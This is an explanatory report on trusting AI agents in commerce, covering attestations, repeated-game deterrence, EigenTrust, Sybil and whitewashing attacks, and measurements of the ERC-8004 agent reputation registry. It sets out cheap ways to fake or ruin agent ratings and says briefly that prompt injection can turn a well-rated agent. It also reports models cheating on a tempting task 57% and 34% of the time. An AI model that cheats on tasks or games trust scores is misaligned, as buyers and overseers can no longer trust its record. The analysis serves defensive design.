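Evidence that does not show an agent is safe can still make cheating harder. A supplier that must attest its filter can cheat only by defeating the filter or the chip, or in a way the evidence does not cover. Jin and colleagues argue that such evidence helps honest developers, who can win customers by proving that they use a guardrail instead of asking customers to take their word for it.

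| Evidence | Cheating it prevents if its assumptions hold | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attested filter | Advertising a filter that is not running | An occasional missed message does little harm |
| Range proof on a signed reading | Lying about whether the reading met the limit | The limit is the whole requirement, and the buyer trusts the signer |
| Proof of inference | Substituting a cheaper model | The buyer is paying for that model's output |
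| Attested test score | Inventing a score, or changing the model afterwards | The buyer is comparing models that took the same test |

The tolerance proof is enough for the pump buyer to place an order, because the rule is a number both firms understand and the buyer can measure the housings when they arrive. If the supplier has cheated with false data or shipped a different batch, the buyer can reject the parts, though it will have lost some weeks.

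The buyer cannot recover a leaked drawing. Its evidence covers the software that receives the drawings, but the harm could come from a description the rule omitted, a message the filter wrongly allowed, or an employee with access to the milling machine. If the design is worth far more than the order, the buyer should not send the whole design based on these proofs alone.

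## How reputation deters misconduct, and when it stops working

The supplier's earlier customers may know how it handled their drawings, which helps a new buyer because no proof can show what the supplier will do with the buyer's drawings next month. In a reputation system, customers' reports show the buyer what type of partner it is facing, such as a factory that often misses its tolerances. The reports also deter cheating, because a supplier that betrays one customer may lose others.

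Reputation can help buyers choose suppliers and deter misconduct, but it can do one without the other. A factory with worn machines will miss its tolerances however much it fears bad reports, so the reports warn buyers without improving the parts. If every supplier would sell confidential drawings for the right price, buyers can't use reports to find an honest one, but fear of bad reports may still keep the drawings safe.

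Reputation deters the firm that would lose business, and affects its agent only indirectly. A firm that fears bad reports has reason to choose its agent's model and instructions carefully. This doesn't help much against prompt injection. As Hu and Rong point out, someone can manipulate a well-rated agent during a conversation into acting against its record.

### When future orders outweigh a betrayal

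Game theorists study deterrence with a repeated game, in which a supplier decides in each round whether to keep its promise. Four quantities matter.

- R, the reward, is its profit per round while it keeps its promises and customers trust it.
- T, the temptation, is its profit in the round when it breaks a promise.
- P, the punishment, is its profit per round after customers have stopped trusting it.
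- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a dollar of profit one round later. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower if the supplier is impatient or may not be in business next round.

Suppose customers never trust the supplier again after one betrayal. If it stays honest, its profits are worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). If it cheats now, it gets T once and P in every later round. Honesty pays at least as well when

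R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose the pump supplier earns $10,000 on each order. It could make $50,000 in one round by selling the drawings to a rival, but would then get no more orders. The threshold for δ is (50 − 10)/(50 − 0) = 0.8. If the supplier expects another order with 90% probability and discounts it by a further 2% for the wait, its δ is about 0.88, so it does better by keeping the drawings secret.

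This calculation assumes that customers always find out. If they discover a betrayal only with probability d, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + d(R − P))

With a 10% chance of discovery, it rises from 0.8 to 0.976, and this supplier would sell the drawings. Reputation therefore protects the buyer much better against late or faulty parts, which the buyer will notice, than against a leak, which it may never trace.

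Customers must also share what they find out. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, considers players who meet at random and get T = 2 for cheating a cooperator, R = 1 each if both cooperate and P = 0 each if both cheat. If everyone can see everyone's record, cooperation can last when players value the next round at least half as much as the current one (δ = 0.5), however many players there are. If players remember only their own dealings, a cheat loses only that victim's future cooperation. With 99 possible partners, a δ of 0.995 is then enough by Loiseau's formula, and anything below 0.99 is too low.

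### Two ways to calculate a score

A buyer's agent needs to turn a pile of reports into something it can act on. The beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail introduced in 2002, uses only the number of good reports, r, and bad reports, s:

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

A supplier's score is the expected chance of a good outcome next time, assuming every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first report. A supplier with no history gets 1/2. With nine good reports and one bad one, it gets 10/12, or about 0.83.

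The beta score gives every report the same weight, so ten reports from the supplier's own subsidiaries count as much as ten from strangers. EigenTrust weights each report by the reputation of whoever made it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003).

Each firm i subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with firm j from its satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with 0. It then divides by its total over all firms to get cᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that it gives to j. Every firm has one unit of trust to share out, so filing thousands of reports gives it no extra influence. The system updates each firm's score t repeatedly:

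new tᵢ = (1 − a) × Σⱼ cⱼᵢtⱼ + a × pᵢ

The sum is the trust that firm i receives from the other firms, weighted by their own scores. The last term gives a fixed fraction a of all trust to firms that the designers trust in advance, and pᵢ is firm i's share of that fraction.

Suppose A is the only firm in the starting set and a = 0.2. A has had eight satisfactory dealings with B and two with C, and B has dealt only with A. C and D praise only each other.

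| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| After two updates | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Final scores | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Without the starting set (a = 0), C and D would end up with all the trust, because A keeps passing some to C and none comes back. The starting set reduces their share, but they still get a third of the trust from two genuine dealings.

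In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of the network's members were colluding. Kamvar and colleagues stress that no member of the starting set may belong to the colluding group. A file-sharing network could start with its own designers, but rival manufacturers would have to agree on which firms to start with. The scores are also relative, so the best firm in a bad market still gets a high score. Because negative totals become 0, a firm that cheated A looks the same in A's ratings as one that A has never dealt with.

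### What 300 clean dealings can show

Suppose the supplier has completed 300 orders without a complaint. If each order independently had the same chance p of failing, the probability of 300 successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the buyer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

The bound holds for a milling machine with a steady rate of random faults, but not for a supplier that chooses when to fail. A firm that plans to behave well on 300 orders for brackets and then steal the first valuable drawing has the same record after those orders as an honest firm. More bracket orders would not separate the two, because the dishonest firm would fill those honestly as well. The bound also stops applying when the supplier replaces its agent's model, because a different agent handled the 300 orders.

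The theft barely lowers the score, either. After 300 good reports, the beta score is 301/302, or 0.997. One bad report lowers it to 0.993, whether the supplier shipped a scratched bracket or sold the buyer's design.

Giving less weight to old reports makes the score respond faster. If each new dealing reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a long clean record counts as ten good reports and scores 0.92, and one bad report lowers this to 0.83. But the equivalent of ten dealings is too little evidence to support a claim about a 1% failure rate. Weighting reports by the value of the order also helps, but it requires firms to disclose what they paid.

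### Fake identities

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to gain influence. This is especially easy with AI agents, since an operator can start another copy in seconds. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a network can do little to prevent such attacks without an authority that vouches for identities.

One defence against fake identities is to make every newcomer solve a computational puzzle. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member can pass as 1,000 members. Unless everyone solves the puzzles at the same time, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

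Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't reliably keep out fake identities. If the network admits anyone whom five members recommend, five colluding members can admit as many fake identities as they like. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even one weak attacker can gain 200 identities by presenting a new one to each group of five.

Douceur concludes that, to prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, a network without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources and simultaneous identity checks across the whole system. If it relied on vouching, it would also have to require more vouchers than there are faulty members. These conditions are unrealistic for a large network. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* therefore lists trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks completely. Firms would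 then depend on a central body, which must find a way to ensure that each firm gets exactly one identity.

A better scoring rule can reduce the harm from fake identities, but *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric rule resists Sybil attacks. A symmetric rule scores members only by the pattern of reports, regardless of who made them. An attacker can therefore copy the entire network, with a fake counterpart for every member and the same reports among them. The counterpart of the most trusted firm then gets the same score as the real one.

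EigenTrust with a starting set treats some firms differently, so it is not symmetric, but it can still be manipulated. If D in the example is a fake identity that C invented, C's score without it would have been 0.09, because when a firm rates nobody, EigenTrust passes that firm's trust to the starting set. Inventing D doubled C's score to 0.18.

Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which asymmetric rules resist Sybil attacks. One such rule uses maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes of limited width. Suppose the buyer trusts another manufacturer up to 5 units, and that manufacturer trusts the supplier up to 2. At most 2 units can flow from the buyer to the supplier, so the supplier scores 2. Any fake identities the supplier creates can receive trust only through the same pipe, so none can score more than 2. Post, Shah and Mislove apply this method to online marketplaces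 in a system called Bazaar, where successful past sales form the pipes.

This rule has two drawbacks. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that an attacker can still profit from many small scores. If the supplier creates 100 identities and the buyer calculates each score separately, all 100 can score 2. A buyer that risks $2,000 on every partner with that score could lose $200,000 to one attacker. The second drawback, which matters more in this purchase, is that even an honest supplier scores 0 if no chain of past dealings connects it to the buyer.

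### The price of a fresh start

A firm with a bad record can also return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. If buyers treat newcomers well, a supplier can sell one customer's drawings, change its name and start again. Treating newcomers badly discourages this but also harms honest ones. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how large that harm has to be.

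In their model, players meet at random, with the same payoffs as in Loiseau's game. In each round a fraction α of them leaves and newcomers take their place. If nobody can change names, almost everyone cooperates and the average payoff is close to 1 per round. If new names are free, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who often exploit them. The average payoff then falls to

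1 − α/(2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, this is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If everyone instead stopped cooperating as soon as anyone cheated, that would deter cheating without putting newcomers at a disadvantage, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

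Dues can take many forms. People who traded Magic game cards online expected the trader without a reputation to send cards first. A new supplier could offer the pump manufacturer a discount or accept a small trial order. In the model, a discount is better because the buyer gains what the newcomer gives up, whereas a trial order smaller than necessary wastes some of the benefit for both. In practice, the buyer also learns something about the quality of the parts from a trial order, but the model leaves this out.

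A market could instead charge an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat would keep out poorer honest firms.

Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that a participant can obtain only once in each market. A certifier checks the applicant's real identity, then uses a blind signature to sign a new public key without seeing it. Other firms then know that the key's owner can't get a second one, but neither they nor the certifier can tell who the owner is. This restores full cooperation in the model. Among companies, the certifier would also have to decide whether a new subsidiary counts as a new firm.

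### Why good reputations fade

Deterrence can fail even when names are permanent and every report is honest. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived firm that serves a series of customers. The firm may be committed to good conduct even when it is unprofitable, or it may behave well only when doing so is profitable. Customers see only the results of its conduct, which also depend on chance.

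Suppose a careful supplier gets good reports on 95% of its orders and a careless one on 80%. Customers who think a supplier is 50% likely to be committed to being careful, and who expect uncommitted suppliers to be careless, will lower their estimate to 20% after one bad report. Customers who were 99% sure will lower theirs only to 96%, because bad luck is the more likely explanation.

Each small lapse does little harm to an excellent reputation, so a supplier that isn't committed to good conduct will be tempted to cut corners now and then. Over many orders, the extra bad reports expose it. Cripps and colleagues proved that customers eventually learn, with probability 1, that such a supplier isn't committed, so it can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest in a single dealing.

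The theorem concerns the very long run, and a patient firm can profit from its reputation for a long time before that. The theorem also assumes imperfect monitoring. Cripps and colleagues note that if customers could observe conduct perfectly, one lapse would expose the firm, and a permanent reputation would be possible. Better evidence about conduct, such as attested logs, should therefore help reputations last.

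They suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about what type the firm is. For AI agents, changes of model may do this, because customers have reason to watch an agent closely again after each one. But the same doubt makes the agent's earlier record less informative.

### Evidence from human markets

Online marketplaces show that reputation has real but limited value. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a controlled experiment in which an established seller of vintage postcards offered matching lots under its own highly rated name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. In a smaller experiment with new names only, one or two negative reports had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

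A premium of this size would weaken deterrence in the pump purchase. Suppose an order costs $60,000 and a supplier caught selling drawings could return under a new name, losing only 8.1% of the price. It would then lose $4,860 an order instead of its whole $10,000 profit, and the δ needed to keep it honest would rise from 0.8 to 0.89. This is only an illustration, because postcards and machined parts are different goods, but it shows how much the first calculation depended on customers shunning the supplier completely.

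Ratings also tend to cluster at the top. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* (Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, 2015) examined more than 600,000 Airbnb properties and found that nearly 95% had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars out of 5. Hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8. Some of the difference may come from guests choosing properties that suit them.

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports stronger evidence of inflation in an online labour market, where scores rose over the years by more than better work could explain. It attributes the inflation to employers not wanting to harm the workers they rated. As ratings rise, a merely good rating harms a worker more, so employers feel pressure to give the top score. AI agents might rate more strictly, but language models also tend to say what others want to hear.

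### How firms exploit a good record

The deterrence condition fails when a firm knows it is about to leave, because its δ is then 0 and any T above R is worth taking. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) gives the example of a storage network member who faithfully keeps other people's backups, then throws them away. The damage can far exceed the value of the earlier good service. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback than usual just before they left. Some may have been exploiting their good record, while others may have left because business was already going badly.

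One remedy is to let a departing firm sell its name, which gives it a reason to protect the name's value to the end. But customers may not know who now owns the name, and a dishonest firm could buy a good record instead of earning one. A deposit that the firm gets back only some time after its last order would avoid these problems but tie up the firm's money.

Two colluding firms can build a record without serving anyone by repeatedly buying from each other, sending the same money back and forth, and reporting every sale as a success. A marketplace can make this expensive by accepting reports only on sales that pass through it and charging a fee on each. At 3%, 300 fake sales of $1,000 each would cost the colluders $9,000. Honest firms would pay the same fees, though, and a supplier would still profit from spending $9,000 on a record that let it obtain drawings worth $50,000.

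Retaliation suppresses honest complaints. When eBay's buyers and sellers could both rate each other, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer who received a refund larger than the purchase price and a request not to post a negative comment. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, but this also stopped sellers from warning each other about bad buyers. In the pump purchase, the same rule would leave the supplier unprotected against a manufacturer that misused its process records.

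*Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers became more satisfied after the change, but that poorly rated sellers did not leave in greater numbers. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from existing sellers behaving better, not from buyers driving out the bad ones.

False reports are hardest to detect when nobody can check the outcome independently. Peer prediction, which Loiseau explains in detail, pays each rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's. Suppose half of all suppliers are good and give 85% of customers a good experience, while the rest give 45% of customers one. The probability that a supplier's next customer has a good experience is then 54% if the last customer had a bad one and 71% if the last customer had a good one.

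The system uses the customer's report to calculate how likely another rater is to give each possible report. It then pays the customer the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the other rater's actual report, plus a constant. Before the constant is added, a customer who had a bad experience earns −0.69 on average by telling the truth and −0.76 by lying. Customers therefore earn the most by reporting honestly if the other raters are honest.

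The system has to fund these payments and know the percentages in advance. If everyone always reports a good experience, raters also have no reason to report anything else. In this example they would each earn −0.34, more than by telling the truth, so a group of raters could gain by agreeing to praise everyone.

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many systems protect themselves only by keeping their algorithms secret, avoiding high-stakes uses or relying on side information to spot manipulators. He proposes a system with a proven guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. The need is already practical for AI agents. On ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry that records ratings of agents, faking or ruining a reputation typically costs less than six cents, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

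## What happened when AI agents were given public reputation scores

ERC-8004 is a standard for public records about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, and a fake reputation in its registry costs a few cents. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can delete or rewrite an entry. Developers from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025 so that agents of different organisations could assess each other without a marketplace company in the middle (Singh, *What is ERC-8004?*, 2026). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

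### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, an NFT like those traded as digital art. The token can link to a registration file, in which the operator describes the agent and lists addresses for reaching it, such as its A2A card. The operator may leave the link empty, and the registry does not check the description. Whoever owns the token controls the entry and can sell the token.

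Anyone with a blockchain account can rate any agent in the reputation registry, except the agent's owner and the operators the owner has authorised. A rating is a number, possibly negative, with up to two tags for what it measures, such as "uptime". The rater can add a link to a file with details of the task and a proof of payment, but the registry does not require or check this file. The registry stores the number and the tags. If the rater later withdraws the rating, the registry marks it as withdrawn but keeps it visible. To read a score, the buyer's agent lists the raters it wants to count, and the registry returns the average of their ratings.

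The original draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had a stricter rule about who could rate an agent. When an agent accepted a task, it also authorised the client to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but the version that went live dropped both restrictions. Under the old rule, a rival would have had to get an agent to accept a task before it could ruin the agent's score, though an agent could still have authorised its own fake clients.

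An operator can use the validation registry to ask an independent validator to check a piece of work and score it from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the task, examine an attestation or verify a proof of inference, so these checks could add much stronger evidence to the ratings. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the main networks by May 2026. According to Singh, who writes for the blockchain company Alchemy, the developers withdrew the registry to rework it with TEE specialists, and the official deployment still lacked it in September.

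### Many names and few working agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three busiest networks up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
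| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations show no sign of a working agent. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and operators had registered nearly half of the agents in batches of up to 182. Across the three networks, about half of the agents with a usable description had the same one, which advertised a trading agent. Bulk registration can be innocent. The platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

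Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) calls adoption on Ethereum "registration-heavy but operationally shallow". *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June had no clients on record, and that agents rarely rated other agents. Readers of that study objected that the blockchain may not record most of the agents' business.

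The registries have kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings, while Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings. These counts come from a public summary service and do not fit well with earlier ones, since they show fewer identities on Base than Xiong and colleagues found in May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the total had passed 550,000 by October.

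### Ratings that do not add up

A buyer's agent that asked for a plain average would often get a meaningless number, because raters variously entered scores out of 100, scores out of 5, yes-or-no answers and an agent's revenue in dollars. If a supplier had a 5 for quality, a 1 for being reachable and a 1,600 for revenue, its average would be about 535. Filtering by tag helps only partly, because raters also used the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, for example, ratings tagged "review" included both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100.

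Scores do not carry over between networks either. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* notes that an agent on five networks has five unrelated identities, and proposes a way to link them. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found no significant correlation between their two scores.

Few ratings come with any evidence that the rater ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol for small automatic payments between programs, and found that only 6.2% had. Some of the others may have paid by another method or used a free service, so this does not show that their ratings were invented. Declaring a payment did not make a rating more credible, because the registry accepts whatever the rater writes. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings with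 a declared proof of payment and the same share of those with no evidence.

### The price of a better score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone wants to raise the average to τ by adding k ratings at the maximum value, vmax. The new average is (nm + k·vmax)/(n + k). Setting this to at least τ and solving for k gives the formula that Xiong and colleagues use:

k = ⌈n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ)⌉

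The brackets mean that k is rounded up to a whole number. Suppose the supplier has 10 ratings averaging 80, the maximum is 100, and buyers' agents accept only suppliers that score at least 90. Then

k = 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10

At Base's median price of $0.0027 a rating, the 10 new ratings the supplier needs to cross the threshold would cost 2.7 cents. If it had 300 earlier ratings instead of 10, it would need 300 new ones, which would cost 81 cents. It would not need many accounts, since the registry lets one account rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base had rated a single agent 1,181 times.

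Most agents have so few ratings that their scores are even easier to manipulate. On each network, the median rated agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach a score of 90.

The formula assumes a maximum rating of 100, but the deployed registry has practically no maximum, so the supplier could raise its average from 80 to 90 with a single rating of 190. The registry also accepts large negative ratings. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to 0.

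Little money has been at stake so far. The agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median total of 70 cents and a mean of $16.74. The researchers did not investigate whether anyone had lost money because of a manipulated score. But a score that can be faked for cents could do little to protect drawings that the supplier could sell for $50,000.

### How the study flagged fake reviewers

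A new blockchain account needs some cryptocurrency to pay the network's fees, and the ledger records which account first supplied it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's money back through these first funders. If several reviewers' money came from the same source, on one network or across several, they flagged those reviewers as a possible coordinated group.

This rule can flag genuine customers. Thousands of unrelated people may withdraw their first money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and a company may pay the fees so that its real users can leave reviews. The study excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), which removes some of these services, but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary account. The percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore uncertain.

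The rule can also miss fake reviewers. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. The main rule missed this group because the money came through a contract.

The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination than their shared funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the network's total, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. Twenty independent customers seem unlikely to have produced that pattern.

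Ratings from accounts under common control are not always false praise. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged ratings may be automated measurements from a monitoring service that uses several accounts. Even so, a buyer that counted these accounts as separate customers would greatly overestimate how much evidence it had.

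### Who should filter the ratings

Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs for the standard.

- Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it.
- Fix a unit and a range for each tag.
- Replace the average with a median or a similar measure, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that anyone can verify.
- Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, for example through a deposit.
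- Treat accounts with a common funder as one reviewer by default.

These repairs depend on one another. A median would neutralise the rating of −155,000, but not the ten ratings of 100 in the worked example. Ten 80s and ten 100s have a median of 90, so the attack would still succeed for the same 2.7 cents. Requiring a payment adds little if the payment can be tiny and goes to a colluder. The x402 payments that Jin, Wu and colleagues measured on Base averaged about 5.5 cents. An attacker could evade the funding test by funding each account from a different exchange. Together the repairs would make an attack slower and more expensive, but Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested them.

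The standard's designers acknowledged in their drafts that Sybil attacks were possible, but they expected outside services, not the registry, to decide which reviewers to believe. They see the registry's job as making ratings public in a common format. Singh adds that participants in early discussions of the proposal argued that a single official score would invite monopoly and gaming. Leaving the filtering to outside services is reasonable, because filters can improve without any change to the registry, and a buyer of machined parts may need a different filter from a currency trader. But Xiong and colleagues found that the expected system for rating the reviewers did not yet exist.

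A filter also has to start with some trusted reviewers, as EigenTrust does. If the pump manufacturer already knows an honest customer of the supplier, it can ask that customer directly. The registry would help more if, say, a trade association published a list of its members' accounts, so that a buyer's agent could count only their ratings. Companies might hesitate to join, because public ratings would let rivals see who buys from whom.

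Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the buyer's losses instead of trying to identify fake reviewers. Their system, AgentValve, builds on the maximum-flow method, which let 100 identities each exploit the same $2,000 of trust. AgentValve prevents this by reserving capacity for every payment, so while one identity holds the $2,000, the other 99 can receive nothing through the same link. A good report frees the capacity, and a bad report removes it permanently.

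In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. AgentValve still needs a starting set of honest members. Its limit applies only to payments, so it would cap the manufacturer's loss on a deposit for the housings but not its loss from a leaked drawing.

### Scores from an authority

A buyer could instead rely on an organisation that checks its sources before it issues a score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes this for AGTP, a draft protocol for agents, and models it on credit ratings. Credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax collect reports of people's payments and turn them into scores with their own formulas. Lenders choose which bureau to believe. Hood invites these bureaus and new competitors to score agents the same way.

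The issuer would give each agent a signed score from 0 to 1, with the time it was calculated. A new agent would start between 0.4 and 0.6. The issuer could also publish separate scores for the agent's identity checks, attestations, past behaviour, reputation among other agents and compliance with policy. Hood leaves the formula to the issuer and recommends that it publish a description of it. A related Ethereum draft would let verification companies give an agent a risk score from 0 to 100 and show the detailed findings only to the agent's owner.

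An issuer that knows its sources can refuse reports from unrecognised accounts, so an attacker would gain nothing by creating 10,000 new ones. It can also investigate disputes, whereas on ERC-8004 anyone can reply to a rating but nobody rules on it. The drawback is dependence on the issuer. Hood concedes that the protocol can't stop a compromised issuer from giving any agent any score, and suggests comparing several issuers and recording their scores in a public log. An issuer also knows little more than the buyer does about a supplier with no history.

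Hood also limits how old a score may be. The recommended maximum is 24 hours for reading information and 30 seconds for a purchase. But issuers may refresh purchasing agents' scores as rarely as every five minutes, and a score would then be recent enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time.

A more serious problem is that the timestamp shows when the issuer calculated the score, not which software the evidence describes. If the supplier replaced its agent's model a minute ago, a score calculated ten seconds ago could still be based entirely on the old model's behaviour.

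### A new model under an old name

The comparison with credit is weakest here, because a borrower's habits usually change slowly, while an operator can change an agent's conduct by editing one setting, such as which model it runs. In peralice's small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time and its successor, Fable 5.2, 34% of the time in the version that did not mention a benchmark.

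A supplier that moved its agent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 could keep the same name, token and score. The old record might then make the agent look worse than it was, or better if the supplier had instead gone back to an older model, perhaps to save money.

A long record hides such a change. Suppose the supplier has 300 good reports when it installs a worse model, and four of the next ten orders go wrong. Its beta score falls only to 0.984, but it would be 0.58 if the buyer counted only orders since the change.

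Another difficulty is that agents from many suppliers may run the same model and share its faults. Suppose a particular message makes an agent reveal its customers' drawings. If ten suppliers' agents each had an independent 1% chance of this flaw, the chance that all ten had it would be 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten used one model with a 1% chance of the flaw, the chance would be 1%. All ten could have excellent records until somebody discovered the message, and then all ten could fail on the same day. A buyer that divided its drawings among several suppliers would therefore be less protected than it seemed.

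Shared software also has an advantage, because customers of every supplier that runs the same model can learn from one customer's bad experience, provided that the record names the model. ERC-8004 lets an operator add a version number to an agent's entry, but does not require one or check that it is correct.

A customer can't assume that the same firm is still behind an agent's name. Singh warns that whoever buys an old identity also acquires the good ratings its previous owner earned. In the public discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, one developer objected that an agent might not perform as before once it has been sold.

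### What a record should attach to

| Record attached to | What it helps to predict | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's name or token | Little on its own | The owner can sell it or replace everything behind it |
| The operator | Whether the firm keeps its promises | The firm's agents may differ, and a new subsidiary may start clean |
| The model version | Tendencies and faults that copies share | Prompts, tools and filters also affect conduct |
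| The measurement | How exactly this software behaves | Every update starts a new record |

A reputation record meant to deter misconduct should attach to the operator, because the operator decides what to install and loses orders if customers complain. This requires an identity that the operator cannot easily replace, such as a company registration that an authority has checked. A record meant to predict how an agent will handle a task should attach to the software. The buyer then needs an attestation or a proof of inference to confirm that the supplier is running that software, because the supplier could otherwise claim to run the version with the best record.

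If a record were attached only to the measurement, a supplier could avoid being linked to past complaints by changing a comma in a measured file to get a new hash. The record would also be too short to be useful. A supplier that completes ten orders a week and installs a security patch every week would never have more than ten orders under one measurement. Ten orders without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%, compared with about 1% for 300 such orders.

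Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, proposes that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, network address, model or software version, spending authority and evidence of past conduct. After the housings arrive, the manufacturer's agent could file a report that names the supplier's firm, the model and the attested measurement. Later buyers could then group such reports to judge the firm on all its orders, the model on orders from every supplier that uses it, and the exact software on the few orders it has handled.

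A buyer could also keep part of the old record when the software changes. If the buyer gave the 300 earlier reports a tenth of their weight, the supplier with four failures in ten orders would score 0.88, compared with 0.984 using the full record and 0.58 after a fresh start. A small security patch might justify keeping nearly all the old weight, while a new model might justify keeping very little. To set these weights well, buyers would need to know how closely an agent's conduct under one model resembles its conduct under the next. They can't learn this from the ERC-8004 ratings, because the ratings do not reliably show which model an agent was running when it earned them.

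## Combining proofs, reputation and financial stakes

If an attestation identifies the software a supplier runs today, the buyer knows which of the supplier's past ratings still apply. Other combinations of methods also make up for what one method lacks.

| Gap in one mechanism | What can fill it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A zero-knowledge proof may rest on a false number | An attestation that an approved program read the number from its source | The source itself may be wrong |
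| Proofs do not show what the supplier will do next | Its reputation, or a deposit it can lose | Cheating that nobody detects |
| A new supplier has no reputation | Proofs about its software and products, or a deposit | Honest newcomers may be unable to afford the deposit |
| Ratings may come from fake customers | Certified identities and proof of payment | Real firms can still praise each other falsely |
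| A deposit deters only if someone can prove misconduct | Signed logs and commitments | Some misconduct leaves no record |

No combination of mechanisms protects the buyer completely. If an employee photographs the drawings in the workshop, no proof covers the act, and the buyer may never learn enough to complain or claim a deposit.

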